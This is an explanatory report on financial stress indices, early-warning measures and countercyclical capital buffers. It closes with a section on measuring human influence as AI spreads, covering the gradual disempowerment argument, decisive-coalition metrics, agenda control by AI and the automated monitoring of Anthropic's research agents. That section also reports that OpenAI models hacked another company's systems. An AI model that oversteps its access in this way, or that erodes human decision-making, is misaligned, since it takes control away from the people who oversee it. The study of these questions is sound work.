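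Results on British data were more mixed. *Non-stationary Financial Risk Factors and Macroeconomic Vulnerability for the UK* (2024) compared the CISS method with indices built from statistical factors, including one designed for the paper. The factor-based indices forecast downside risk well at short horizons, and the CISS did so at one year. The CISS result is in tension with Chavleishvili and Kremer, who emphasise the index's short-term predictive power. The UK paper's explanation is that the CISS picks out stress that affects several markets together, which leads to longer crises.

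Central banks have found these results good enough to use. Plaasch and Röthig (2025), in *A Growth-at-Risk model for the German economy*, compared many specifications for the Bundesbank, partly by how well each predicted data outside the sample. Their preferred specification links the 10 per cent quantile of German growth to an index of German financial stress.

### Warnings from measures of vulnerability

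The credit-to-GDP gap, which compares the ratio of credit to GDP with its own trend, is the early-warning indicator that has been in use the longest. Its reputation owes much to Mathias Drehmann and co-authors at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), who compared many candidate indicators across countries and past banking crises. They found that the gap was the best guide to when banks should build up extra capital. Credit spreads were better at showing when to release it, because they move when banks are already in distress.

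Not every study has confirmed the first half of this. Hartwig, Meinerding and Schueler (2020) required a good indicator to signal both financial crises and the severe losses of growth that make a crisis systemic. They concluded that, by this standard, the gap was not an indicator of systemic risk for the G7 countries. The test is harder than the usual one and arguably closer to what supervisors care about, since a banking crisis that barely reduces growth isn't systemic under most definitions.

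The d-SRI has a stronger record. Lang and colleagues build it as a weighted average of six normalised early-warning indicators. It rises years ahead of crises, and its level at the start of a crisis is highly correlated with the size of the later fall in GDP. The ECB (2018) reported that high values of the related index that also counts spillovers from other countries contained information about large declines in growth three to four years later.

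That long delay makes the d-SRI hard to act on. In euro area countries, a jump in the indicator goes with less downside risk to growth in the short run and more in the medium run. Economic conditions look good during a credit boom, so a supervisor who warns early may have to defend the warning through several years of excellent figures.

The d-SRI also shows that reducing many indicators to one number does not make a tool late. It moves years before a crisis because it consists mostly of slow changes in debt, house prices and trade balances. The CISS is also a single number, but it moves with the crisis because it consists almost entirely of market prices. A heatmap filled with credit spreads would be just as late. Reichlin, Ricco and Hasenzagl tested both kinds of input in *Financial Variables as Predictors of Real Growth Vulnerability*. They found that credit spreads were correlated with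 the worst growth outcomes but gave little advance information about them, whereas the debt of households and non-financial companies gave an early signal.

Vulnerability heatmaps have also looked good in hindsight. The one by Aikman and colleagues at the Federal Reserve shows imbalances rising in the United States through the mid-2000s. Its summary measures led the credit-to-GDP gap by a year or more, which is useful because new capital rules take a year to have any effect. But they published it in 2015, after the crisis had shown which imbalances mattered.

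The same problem affects the d-SRI. Macrosynergy's *Signaling systemic risk*, a summary for investors, explains that the ECB's researchers chose one measure for each category of vulnerability based on its early-warning qualities. An index made of measures that warned of past crises will do well when tested on those same crises. The d-SRI's advantage over the credit-to-GDP gap may shrink in the future, though its broader set of inputs still makes it less likely to miss a crisis that begins outside the credit market.

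Hartwig and colleagues' results also suggest that analysts may be able to measure systemic risk consistently only after an indicator has passed its turning point. In 2005, someone watching a rising measure of credit could see that it was high but not whether it was near its peak. If it kept rising for another three years, the early warning would have looked like a false alarm for most of that time. Leading indicators are therefore much better at showing that danger is building than at showing when it will arrive.

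### Danielsson's objection to the CISS

Jon Danielsson, an economist who studies systemic risk, thinks the CISS was too low before the crisis and peaked too late. It was at its lowest in the five years before the crisis, when banks were taking the risks that caused it, and Danielsson complains that it signalled that everything was fine. By his figures, it peaked at 0.8391 in December 2008, when he says the worst was over, and its annual average was highest in 2009. He argues that an indicator that peaks after a crisis must be faulty, just as a measure of the risk that a dam will burst would be faulty if it peaked after the dam had burst.

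In the first working paper on the CISS, Holló and colleagues presented it as a measure of systemic risk that has already materialised, so it registers a crisis rather than warning of one. By that definition, both its low reading in June 2007, when markets were calm, and its high reading in December 2008 were accurate.

The dam comparison is also flawed because banks can fail one after another and, in the threshold model, a new shock does most harm when stress is already high. A further shock at the end of 2008 would have hit an unusually exposed economy. Industrial output was still falling steeply that winter, so it is hard to agree that the index was "too high" because the worst had passed.

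The first half of the objection is more convincing, as a point about how people read the index. Saxo, a Danish broker, introduced the CISS to its clients as "The ECB Systemic Risk Indicator", which contradicts its designers' definition. Anyone who reads it as a measure of systemic risk will be most reassured at the most dangerous point in a boom. Publishing a measure of vulnerability next to the index might prevent this mistake, which a correct definition in a working paper doesn't do.

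Danielsson's complaint about precision is also still partly valid. The ECB reports the index to four decimal places without any margin of error. He points out that if the standard deviation of the figures were 0.1, the jump after the Brexit vote would not be statistically significant, and if it were 0.3, the reading after the vote would be indistinguishable from the one in December 2008. Chavleishvili and Kremer later added a bootstrap test that estimates a level above which stress is abnormal, but it does not show how uncertain an individual reading is.

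Finally, he suggests that the ECB could save money by subscribing to the *Financial Times*, since newspapers and the index react to the same prices at about the same time. The index does add something to other timely sources. *Nowcasting recession risk* combines it with business surveys, using purchasing managers' reports for the United States and a sentiment index for the euro area. Adding financial conditions made it easier to distinguish downturns from expansions as they happened. However, the paper did not compare the index with newspaper coverage, and reports of a bank run would probably have done quite well.

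### Four episodes since 2020

Neither kind of tool predicted the pandemic or was meant to predict a shock from outside finance. The American CISS still showed little stress on 28 February 2020 but was close to its 2008 levels a month later. Saxo put the ECB's index at 0.34 in mid-March, compared with 0.44 in 2012. On those figures, markets were calmer than in the sovereign debt crisis, although output was about to fall much further. This makes sense if the recession came from lockdowns and illness. In simulations by Chavleishvili and Kremer, systemic stress was a major driver of the recession after 2008 but contributed little to the one in 2020. A stress index can therefore measure market stress accurately and still be a poor guide to the size of a recession.

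**The American bank failures of March 2023.** Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and it carried most of them in its accounts at their original cost. It failed on 10 March, a day after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Stress indices were poorly suited to warn of this, because a loss that investors have not noticed barely affects market prices. The weakness would fit under the Federal Reserve's heading of funding risks, but an average or median for all banks could easily have missed it because the problem was extreme at a few medium-sized banks.

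Stress indices were better suited to registering the run itself. The Kansas City index, for example, includes a measure of how much returns differ across bank shares, which should rise when depositors flee some banks and not others. But within days the US authorities guaranteed all deposits at the failed banks, and the Federal Reserve offered new loans against bonds at face value. A modest reading later that month could therefore have reflected either a minor problem or a serious one that the government had contained.

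On 2 April 2025 the United States announced much higher tariffs, and share prices fell sharply. The VIX rose from below 22 before the announcement to close above 50 on 8 April, which pushed up both the Kansas City and OFR indices because they include it. The shock came from a political decision, which no measure of debt or house prices could have predicted. Markets recovered after the government suspended most of the tariffs a week later. The shock seems to have had little lasting effect on estimates of severe risk in Germany, a large exporter. In October 2025, Plaasch and Röthig reported that the tail risk to German growth had fallen over the previous two years, although weaker business sentiment had partly offset the fall.

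A high stress-index reading in April 2025 was a hit if the event to be detected is severe strain in markets, but a false alarm if it is a deep recession within a year. Designers of stress indices would choose the first definition, but the growth-at-risk tests they cite as evidence for their indices use something much closer to the second.

The three regional Federal Reserve indices all stayed below average in March 2026, so there was no crisis for them to register. The gravest official warning in Europe that spring came from the ESRB's General Board and concerned cyber risk. If a serious attack on banks follows, the warning will count as a correct advance warning from a committee, and the stress indices will probably move on the day of the attack. If no attack follows, it will still be unclear whether the board was wrong or banks took precautions in time.

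### Putting the two kinds of measure together

Some central banks now combine vulnerability and stress in one model instead of asking which is better. Chavleishvili and colleagues include both the CISS and a measure of the financial cycle, the slow rise and fall of credit and asset prices. They found that the same sequence of financial shocks does more damage to the euro area at some times than at others. The growth-at-risk model of the ESRB contains the systemic risk indicator, a stress index for each country and the product of the two:

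growth-at-risk = a + b × vulnerability + c × stress + d × (vulnerability × stress) + other factors

The product lets the effect of stress depend on how vulnerable the country already is. If, for illustration, c is −1 and d is −2, a one-unit increase in stress lowers the estimate by 1 point where vulnerability is 0 and by 3 points where it is 1. The regression expresses the old idea that a crisis needs both a weak structure and a shock. It also explains why a spike in stress may pass harmlessly in one year and lead to a recession in another.

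### How few crises there are

The tests use many observations but cover very few crises. Chavleishvili and colleagues had 122 quarters for the euro area, so the worst 5 per cent is about six quarters, several of them probably from the same recession. Holló and colleagues had 294 months, but they warn that the slump after 2007 dominates their threshold results, which may therefore be a poor guide to a future crisis of a different kind.

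Adding countries to the sample helps less than it seems to. The ESRB estimates its model on euro area countries from 1999 to 2025, which gives it thousands of observations at most and far fewer independent events. The banking crises that a dozen countries had in 2008 were largely the same crisis. If an indicator rose beforehand in all twelve, counting that as twelve correct warnings overstates the evidence for it.

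A single crisis can change a score substantially. In the ten-year example, the weakest of the three warnings was a reading of 5. If that year's reading had been 3 and a normal year's had been 5, the AUROC would have dropped from 0.81 to 0.71. A single year can therefore produce a gap between two indicators that might look like a clear win for one of them.

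## How readings enter policy decisions

Crises are so rare that no indicator has a record good enough to settle policy alone, but supervisors still have to decide how much capital banks should hold. They use the readings, for example, when setting the countercyclical capital buffer. A bank that falls short of the buffer can stay open, but it faces limits on dividends and bonuses. The main aim is to give banks capital they can use in a crisis, so that they keep lending. Higher requirements may also restrain a credit boom. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, treats this as a side benefit in its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010).

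### From a credit gap to a capital requirement

The committee's rule turns the credit-to-GDP gap into a benchmark rate, which EU authorities publish every quarter as their "buffer guide". The rate is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, the sum of a bank's assets after each is multiplied by a weight for its riskiness.

- If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the guide is zero.
- If the gap is between 2 and 10 points, the guide is 0.3125 × gap − 0.625.
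- If the gap is 10 points or more, the guide is 2.5 per cent.

A gap of 6 gives 1.875 − 0.625, or 1.25 per cent. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €1.25 billion of capital. EU authorities set the actual rate in steps of 0.25 percentage points. A bank that lends in several countries applies the average of their rates, weighted by its lending in each. A bank with 60 per cent of its lending in a country at 2 per cent and the rest in a country at 0.5 per cent would have a rate of 1.4 per cent.

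The rule has the same faults as the gap. In the earlier example of a two-year credit boom, the guide would be at its maximum when the boom ended. Ten years later it would be zero, although borrowers would still owe just as much relative to GDP.

A recession can cause the opposite error. In the earlier example, falling GDP alone raised the credit ratio by almost 8 points. If a country started with a gap of zero, that rise would push its guide to around 1.8 per cent, and banks would have to find more capital during a slump. The Basel Committee warns against following the guide in this situation.

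The ESRB's *Guidance for setting countercyclical buffer rates* (Recommendation 2014/1) describes the formula as "ad hoc". The ESRB considered the gap the best single warning indicator for the EU as a whole, but that doesn't show that a gap of 6 should lead to a buffer rate of 1.25 per cent rather than 1 or 2.

### Guided discretion

Article 136 of the European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) requires each member state to designate a public authority to set the buffer. Under a principle called guided discretion, these authorities must calculate and publish the guide but may depart from it. The ESRB recommends that they explain publicly what information they used and how it affected the rate. If the standard gap suits a country badly, its authority can also calculate another version but must justify the difference.

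*The Countercyclical Capital Buffer* explains that Denmark's Systemic Risk Council follows key indicators in six categories and considers both their level and their recent movement. The Council then uses its judgement to recommend a rate. It can also wait until the next decision, when it will have new information. Waiting is sensible in any one quarter, but the Council will always have a respectable reason to wait because it can always expect more information.

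EU law is slightly biased against delay in the euro area, because the ECB can impose a higher buffer than the national authority has chosen, but not a lower one.

### Raising the buffer and releasing it

Recommendation 2014/1 assigns different indicators to the two decisions, and it names the CISS.

| | Raising the buffer | Keeping, cutting or releasing it |
|---|---|---|
| **What authorities should watch** | Overvalued property, credit growth, external imbalances, bank balance sheets, private debt burdens, mispriced risk, and models that combine these with the credit gap | Stress in bank funding markets, and general systemic stress as measured by a composite such as the CISS |
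| **Kind of measure** | Mostly vulnerability | Stress |
| **When a change usually takes effect** | Up to 12 months after the announcement | Immediately |

The last row explains much of the division. A stress index that rises on the day a crisis begins is useless for deciding when to raise the buffer, because banks would get the order when they were least able to meet it and would have a year to comply. It can still be quick enough for deciding when to release the buffer, because a release frees the capital at once.

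The ESRB chose its indicators for releasing the countercyclical capital buffer based on evidence that market prices gave the best signal in most member states. It says this evidence is weaker than the evidence behind its indicators for raising the buffer, because few market series go back far enough, so it asks authorities to use even more judgement when they release it. The Basel Committee similarly advises authorities not to rely on a jump in credit spreads alone, because spreads may jump for reasons unrelated to the health of banks or borrowers.

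If risks fade without a crisis, the ESRB prefers a gradual release. Similarly, in May 2025 Germany cut a related requirement, the systemic risk buffer on loans secured by homes, from 2 to 1 per cent because the housing market had stabilised.

An authority that cuts the countercyclical buffer should also say how long it expects to wait before raising it again. Otherwise a bank might hold on to the released capital for fear of needing it again within months.

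### The releases of March 2020

Authorities first released the countercyclical capital buffer on a large scale at the start of the pandemic. On 11 March 2020 the Bank of England cut its buffer rate from 1 per cent to zero, cancelled a planned rise to 2 per cent, and said no increase would take effect for two years. Within days Denmark and Sweden also cut their rates to zero, from 1 and 2.5 per cent respectively, and Norway cut its rate from 2.5 to 1 per cent.

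These authorities pointed to the economic damage they expected from the pandemic and the need to keep banks lending. Their decision did not require a stress index to cross a set threshold. Stress was rising steeply as they met, so the indices supported the decision, but the authorities could see from the news that businesses were about to lose much of their income. Banks had not yet reported the losses the buffer was meant to absorb.

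When GDP collapsed that spring, credit ratios rose, as in the example above, so the credit-gap guide, strictly applied, would have pointed towards more capital. In Britain, the guide had not supported the buffer even before then. The country's credit gap was well below zero, so the formula gave a buffer rate of zero. The Bank of England had a buffer to release only because it had used its discretion to set a higher rate.

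It is hard to tell how much the releases helped. Governments guaranteed business loans and central banks lent cheaply in the same weeks, so lending might have held up without the releases.

### Why no index decides alone

Releasing capital buffers automatically would require a threshold, and there have been too few crises to set one precisely. After the Brexit vote of June 2016, the CISS rose above some of Holló and colleagues' estimates of the level at which stress begins to harm output, but not above their preferred one. A trigger set at one of the lower estimates would have released capital across the euro area. In July 2016 the Bank of England, which had no such trigger, cancelled a rise in its buffer to 0.5 per cent before it took effect. The severe downturn that many feared did not follow, and the Bank began rebuilding the buffer a year later.

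Policy also changes the readings. Suppose a rule released the capital buffer when a stress index rose above 0.3 and restored it when the index fell below 0.2. If the central bank rescued the market for bank funding, the index might fall to 0.15 within a month, and banks would then have to rebuild the buffer while they still depended on the rescue. The same problem develops more slowly with vulnerability measures. If a higher buffer restrains lending, the credit gap shrinks, and someone who looks only at the gap may conclude that the buffer was unnecessary.

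A public body also has to justify its decisions. Higher capital requirements impose costs on banks and perhaps on borrowers, who can reasonably ask for reasons and challenge them. Saying that the index was above 0.3 is a poor answer if nobody can defend that threshold. The Basel Committee considers the guide useful for accountability even when an authority departs from it, because outsiders can compare the decision with a common reference point.

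These arguments make a stronger case for using judgement than for using any particular amount of it. The ESRB warns against drawing mechanical inferences from its dashboard for similar reasons, and its warning would be equally true for an authority that never acted.

### Inaction

Chavleishvili and colleagues suspect that authorities left to their own discretion tend to do nothing, which they call a potential "inactivity bias". At the end of 2016, 27 of the 28 EU countries had set their countercyclical capital buffer at zero. By December 2019, five years after the buffer's introduction, fewer than one in three had raised it above zero. The rest had no countercyclical buffer to release when the pandemic hit in March 2020, though some cut other capital requirements.

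The incentives make such a bias plausible. An authority that raises the buffer in a boom imposes a visible cost on banks whose loans are performing well, in return for protection that may not matter for years. If no crisis comes, critics can call the precaution a waste, and the authority can't prove it wasn't.

But buffers set at zero don't prove a bias. Many European countries were recovering from a debt crisis in those years, and their credit gaps were far below zero, so the guide also gave a buffer of zero. Binding authorities to the formula would therefore not have raised those buffers, and it would have removed the one Britain had.

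The United States has used its buffer even less. *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2016) set out the Federal Reserve's framework for the largest banks, with an initial rate of zero. The Federal Reserve had first proposed to raise the rate when vulnerabilities were "somewhat above normal". One commenter wanted it to wait until credit growth was excessive. The Federal Reserve refused, arguing that starting early would allow gradual increases, but it changed the wording to "meaningfully above normal". It defined this as vulnerabilities high enough, or likely to become high enough, to cause material unexpected losses if markets or the economy worsened.

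The procedure also favours a buffer rate of zero. Before raising the rate, the Federal Reserve expects to publish a proposal and normally allow at least 30 days for comments. Banks then usually have 12 months to comply. Although the board can leave the rate at zero without taking any action, a buffer above zero lapses a year after it takes effect unless the board votes to keep or change it.

On 6 March 2019 the Federal Reserve voted to keep the countercyclical capital buffer at zero (Federal Reserve, 2019). According to American Banker's *Fed votes against deploying big-bank capital buffer*, the Fed had never deployed the buffer, and the only vote against the decision came from Lael Brainard, a governor who had argued for using it. Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision, defended the decision on the grounds that vulnerabilities were within their normal range, the ABA Banking Journal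 reported. The board assesses vulnerabilities under the same four headings it uses in its *Financial Stability Report*. Brainard and Quarles had access to the same staff analysis but disagreed about how to respond to it, and no dashboard can settle that kind of disagreement.

So the large American banks entered the pandemic with no countercyclical buffer to release. The board kept the rate at zero again in December 2020 (RegReport, *Fed keeps big banks’ capital buffer (CCyB) requirement at 0%*, 2020). The capital rules that US regulators proposed in March 2026 would keep the buffer as a requirement for the largest banks (Mayer Brown, *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements*, 2026), but this would only keep the tool available.

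### A buffer above zero in normal times

European authorities have responded mainly by adopting a "positive neutral" approach, in which an authority aims for a buffer above zero even when it judges risks to be neither subdued nor elevated. Inaction then does less harm, because banks still hold capital that the authority can release.

According to the ESRB's *Annual Report 2025*, 25 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had a positive buffer rate in force or announced by 31 March 2026, and 17 had adopted a positive neutral approach. The 17 include Denmark and Norway, which have not formally set a neutral rate. Denmark raises its buffer "early and gradually", and Norway says its rate should normally be in the upper part of the range from 0 to 2.5 per cent.

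Nobody cut the buffer in the year to March 2026. The ESRB counts six countries that announced increases, and also describes one in Bulgaria. Their reasons differed:

| Country | New rate | Takes effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 2.25% | Second quarter of 2027 | Strong credit growth and an uncertain outlook abroad |
| Croatia | 2% | January 2027 | Elevated vulnerabilities and an expanding financial cycle |
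| Poland | 2% | September 2026 | Reaching the neutral rate |
| Spain | 1% | October 2026 | Reaching the neutral rate |
| Greece | 0.5% | October 2026 | Reaching the neutral rate |

Cyprus raised its buffer rate to 1.5 per cent because cyclical risks were rising. Belgium raised its rate to 1.25 per cent but removed a separate requirement on mortgage loans because it preferred a single broad buffer.

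Greece raised its rate even though it judged cyclical risks to be limited. Under the original design, that judgement would have been a reason to stay at zero. A positive neutral rate reduces the influence of vulnerability indicators, which now matter mostly for deciding how far above neutral to set the rate. But it offers some protection against a shock like the pandemic, which nobody could have predicted from any measure of credit.

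Even so, most of the capital that euro area banks hold in such buffers is in types that authorities do not expect to lower in a crisis. Countercyclical buffers grew by €82.4 billion between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025. Some of this growth is probably a response to 2020, when authorities found that they couldn't release capital they had not already required banks to hold.

### Weighing growth against the risk of a slump

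A positive neutral rate makes inaction less harmful, but an authority still needs a way to decide when to set a higher rate. Chavleishvili and colleagues propose treating this decision as risk management. Tighter policy may reduce growth a little in good times and prevent larger losses in bad ones, so the authority should state how much growth it would give up for a given amount of protection.

They split expected growth into two parts. One covers only expansions and the other, which they call growth shortfall, covers only contractions, with every outcome weighted by its probability. Added together, the two parts equal expected growth. An authority that dislikes contractions gives them a weight λ (lambda) greater than 1, which leads to this objective for each future quarter:

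expected growth + (λ − 1) × growth shortfall

The shortfall is never positive, so it always lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. Here is a made-up choice with λ at 1.5, the value used in the paper:

| | Leave the buffer alone | Raise it |
|---|---|---|
| **Expansion** | 80% chance of 2% growth | 90% chance of 1.4% growth |
| **Contraction** | 20% chance of −3% | 10% chance of −3% |
| **Expected growth** | 1.00 | 0.96 |
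| **Growth shortfall** | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| **Score** | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Raising the buffer lowers expected growth by 0.04 points but still scores higher. It would score lower if λ were below about 1.13. An authority can use data to help set every other number in the table, but λ is a preference that it would have to defend in public.

Chavleishvili and colleagues estimate the outcomes with a model of euro area growth, the CISS and an indicator of the financial cycle. They compare two policies over six normal quarters followed by six quarters of financial crisis. The passive policy lets credit and asset prices run slightly above their median in the normal quarters and fall to their 10th percentile in the crisis. The active policy holds them at the median, then releases buffers so that they fall only to the 20th percentile. If the active policy scores higher across 10,000 simulations, the current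 stance is too loose.

By this measure, the case for tightening was strongest in the late 1990s and the mid-2000s, before the dot-com crash and the global financial crisis. It was weakest after 2008 and during the sovereign debt crisis, when banks were already cutting back.

Authorities can also use the model to decide when to release their buffers. Starting from each quarter's economic conditions, Chavleishvili and colleagues forecast the growth that would follow a year of shocks about as severe as those of 2008–09. If the forecast is in the worst tenth of its history, large shocks have already struck and authorities should release their buffers. The forecast fell that low in 2008–09 and 2011–12.

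These results look better than they would have at the time, because the model's estimates for 2005 use data up to 2018. The comparison also assumes that a severe crisis is coming, which makes it unsurprising that the active policy usually does better, as Chavleishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The model contains no bank capital and assumes that the buffer can move credit and asset prices by the required amount, although the Basel Committee regards restraining a boom as a side benefit of the buffer.

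The proposal would still change how authorities justify leaving the rate unchanged. At present, they can do so after finding some vulnerabilities high and others low. With this model, they would have an estimate of the growth lost by waiting and would need a reason to reject it. Chavleishvili and colleagues offer the model as a complement to the credit gap, which seems the right role for a model with three variables and about 120 quarters of data.

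### What gives a reading its effect

When the buffer works, it is because a particular body is responsible for setting it, so it is clear who must respond if an indicator rises. Recommendation 2014/1 lists the indicators, but it would have little effect if Article 136 did not require a body to set the buffer.

To act on these readings, that body also needs a tool it can tighten as vulnerabilities grow and release when a stress index shows that a crisis has begun. When the ESRB's General Board called cyber risk severe in 2026, it could issue warnings and recommendations, but it had no equivalent of the buffer to raise before an attack and release afterwards.

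Finally, the body has to explain its decisions. Under European Union rules amended in 2019, national authorities notify the ESRB of every change of rate, and the ESRB publishes the rates and the information behind them. This makes an arbitrary decision harder to hide and lets critics test the reasoning behind it, but it does less to prevent inaction. JD Supra reports that the ESRB's second review of Recommendation 2014/1 graded every authority as fully or largely compliant. However, the recommendation does not require any particular rate, so an authority can calculate the gap, publish the indicators and explain its reasoning every quarter while keeping the buffer at zero.

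## Attempts to measure human influence as AI spreads

Researchers who want to track human influence over the economy, culture and the state have about two years of data, most of it from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. They also have several proposed measures and an argument about how people could lose that influence. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can draw on decades of market prices and credit data.

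### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a machine learning conference paper, describes a slower route to catastrophe from AI than the sudden seizure of power in many accounts. It starts with why economies, cultures and states serve people. People control these systems openly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people's work, which gives whoever runs them a reason to keep people reasonably well off.

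A government that raises most of its money by taxing wages needs a healthy, educated workforce, so it has a reason to fund schools and hospitals whether or not its leaders care about citizens. If AI did most of the work and AI companies provided most of the revenue, that reason would weaken. Citizens could still vote, but a strike would achieve very little.

A loss of human influence in one system can then spread to the others. Economic power shapes culture and political decisions, and cultural change alters how people spend and vote. AI may also worsen these systems' existing faults by pursuing their goals more effectively. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. No one has to intend this loss, and each step towards it can look sensible, as each bank's decision to sell can in a fire sale.

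A longer version of the paper proposes separate measures for each system. These include how much of the economy AI controls, how much popular content it creates, and how complex legislation has become, as a sign of whether people can still follow it. The paper concedes that there is no outside reference point for judging how well a civilisation's systems serve people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption, which the paper shares with similar scenarios, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. AI development needs power stations, chip factories and investors, which a society in serious disorder might not supply. People can also interrupt development on purpose. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging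 Face, another AI company.

The paper's abstract partly answers this objection by claiming that even incremental improvements in AI can undermine human influence. A pause would delay the process but would not give back the jobs and decisions that people had already handed over. The objection is stronger against the last step of the argument, since the loss is permanent only if nothing reverses the process for a very long time.

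Other critics doubt that these systems served people well to begin with. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and found that a majority generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection in a footnote, where they claim only that AI threatens whatever alignment with human preferences existing systems have, not that those systems are just. Their argument therefore survives the criticism, but measuring a loss of influence is still difficult. If ordinary citizens already had little influence in 2002, a low reading in 2030 would not show that AI had reduced it, so any measure needs a baseline from before AI spread.

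### Counting who can decide

*Tracking AI Influence* is a small public dashboard about gradual disempowerment, hosted on a personal GitHub page. Its stated purpose is to gather metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society, and it has places for three key indicators and a feed of recent news. Such metrics mostly capture vulnerability, because they measure how far AI has moved into a function, not whether people can still direct it. The news feed is weaker evidence, since the number of stories about AI in government could double in a year only because more journalists took an interest.

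Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, start from decisions instead. They work at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whenever they agree, and minimal if it would no longer be decisive after losing any one of them. The model has three metrics:

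- the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which groups can settle outcomes;
- the size of the minimal coalitions;
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, meaning who belongs to them.

Suppose a board of five decides by majority vote, so any three members form a minimal coalition, and there are ten such coalitions. The board then replaces its human members with AI systems, one at a time.

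| Board | Minimal coalitions | Entirely human | Entirely AI | Average number of humans in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 4 humans, 1 AI | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |

The minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so someone who watched only their size would miss how much their composition changes. Replacing the first human with an AI removes six of the ten coalitions in which humans could decide without AI, and replacing the third lets the AI members decide without any human.

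Counting seats can still understate the change. If the two AI members on the third board are copies of the same model and always vote alike, they need only one human ally to win, whereas the humans can win without them only if all three agree. If three such copies sit on the fourth board, they settle every vote. This is the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model, where a single minimal coalition decides every choice. But a jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, its twelve members, so the number of coalitions is of little use without knowing who is in them.

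Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people lose influence. Two happen together in the example, where humans lose their seats and AI systems gain them. The third is agenda control, where AI decides which options reach the people who vote. If an AI system cuts a list of 200 job applicants to five, the all-human board that picks the winner still has the same ten coalitions. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this mechanism the most subtle because people would never hear of the options AI had excluded. To detect it, an auditor would have to count the shortlisting as a separate decision.

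The composition metric measures a loss that has already happened, at least of formal power. They also propose measuring vulnerability by having organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, which means keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures. Boudreaux expects reversal to be hard because AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly.

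They advise organisations and governments to track the human membership of decisive coalitions over time, and to consider a minimum human presence in high-stakes settings such as elections, military operations and critical infrastructure. No series based on the model has been published yet. Boudreaux says he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. He would also monitor how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a single system handles.

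An override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If doctors reject 10 per cent of an AI system's recommendations one year and 2 per cent the next, they may have stopped checking, or the system may be making fewer mistakes. The rate is useful only alongside an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong.

### An index of power that has no values yet

The proposed AI Power Disparity Index is closer in form to a composite index. It would describe one group's power over another along six dimensions: the resources behind that power, the means of using them, the behaviour it can affect, how much it changes that behaviour, the cost of exerting it and the cost of complying with it. The initial four groups are academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. Each group can have power over the other three, which makes 12 relationships and 72 entries, for which indicators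 must still be chosen.

The designers have not yet chosen the indicators, the data or the publication schedule. They want a panel of experts to settle these in several rounds of anonymous surveys and interviews, with a summary of the group's answers after each round. They would publish the separate relationships as well as a power profile for each group, partly because the dimensions may not be comparable. For instance, it is unclear how many court victories by campaigners would offset a billion dollars of corporate spending.

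Even a finished index would measure the disparity in power among four groups of people, not the influence of humans as a whole. If technology companies gained power over governments, the index would show a widening disparity even though humans still made every decision. It might show no change if all four groups handed their decisions to AI at the same pace. The index could still help, because control of AI by a few companies might be a step towards a wider loss of human influence, but it should not replace a measure of that loss.

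### How much of its research Anthropic says Claude leads

Anthropic already has a data series, but it covers only one kind of work at one company. Its R&D Automation Index rates AI research and development tasks on a scale created by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

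According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work at AL4 rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area measured. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages, and plans to publish the figures regularly. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covers the same release, in which the charted series begins in August 2025.

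Under the definition of "leads", a person still sets the task and supervises it. The index therefore measures vulnerability, meaning how much of the work could continue with little direction. It doesn't show that researchers have lost their say over what the company builds.

The same release includes figures that bear more directly on human control. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automated monitor checks every action by the company's research agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) before it takes effect. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passes about 50 of them to people, or roughly one in 2,000. That share may be enough if the automated review is reliable. If the share fell, it would at least show that people were relying more heavily on automated review.

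The 26 per cent figure is also self-reported. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result as well. In its filing for a stock market listing, quoted in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company tells investors that using Claude internally strengthens its leading position.

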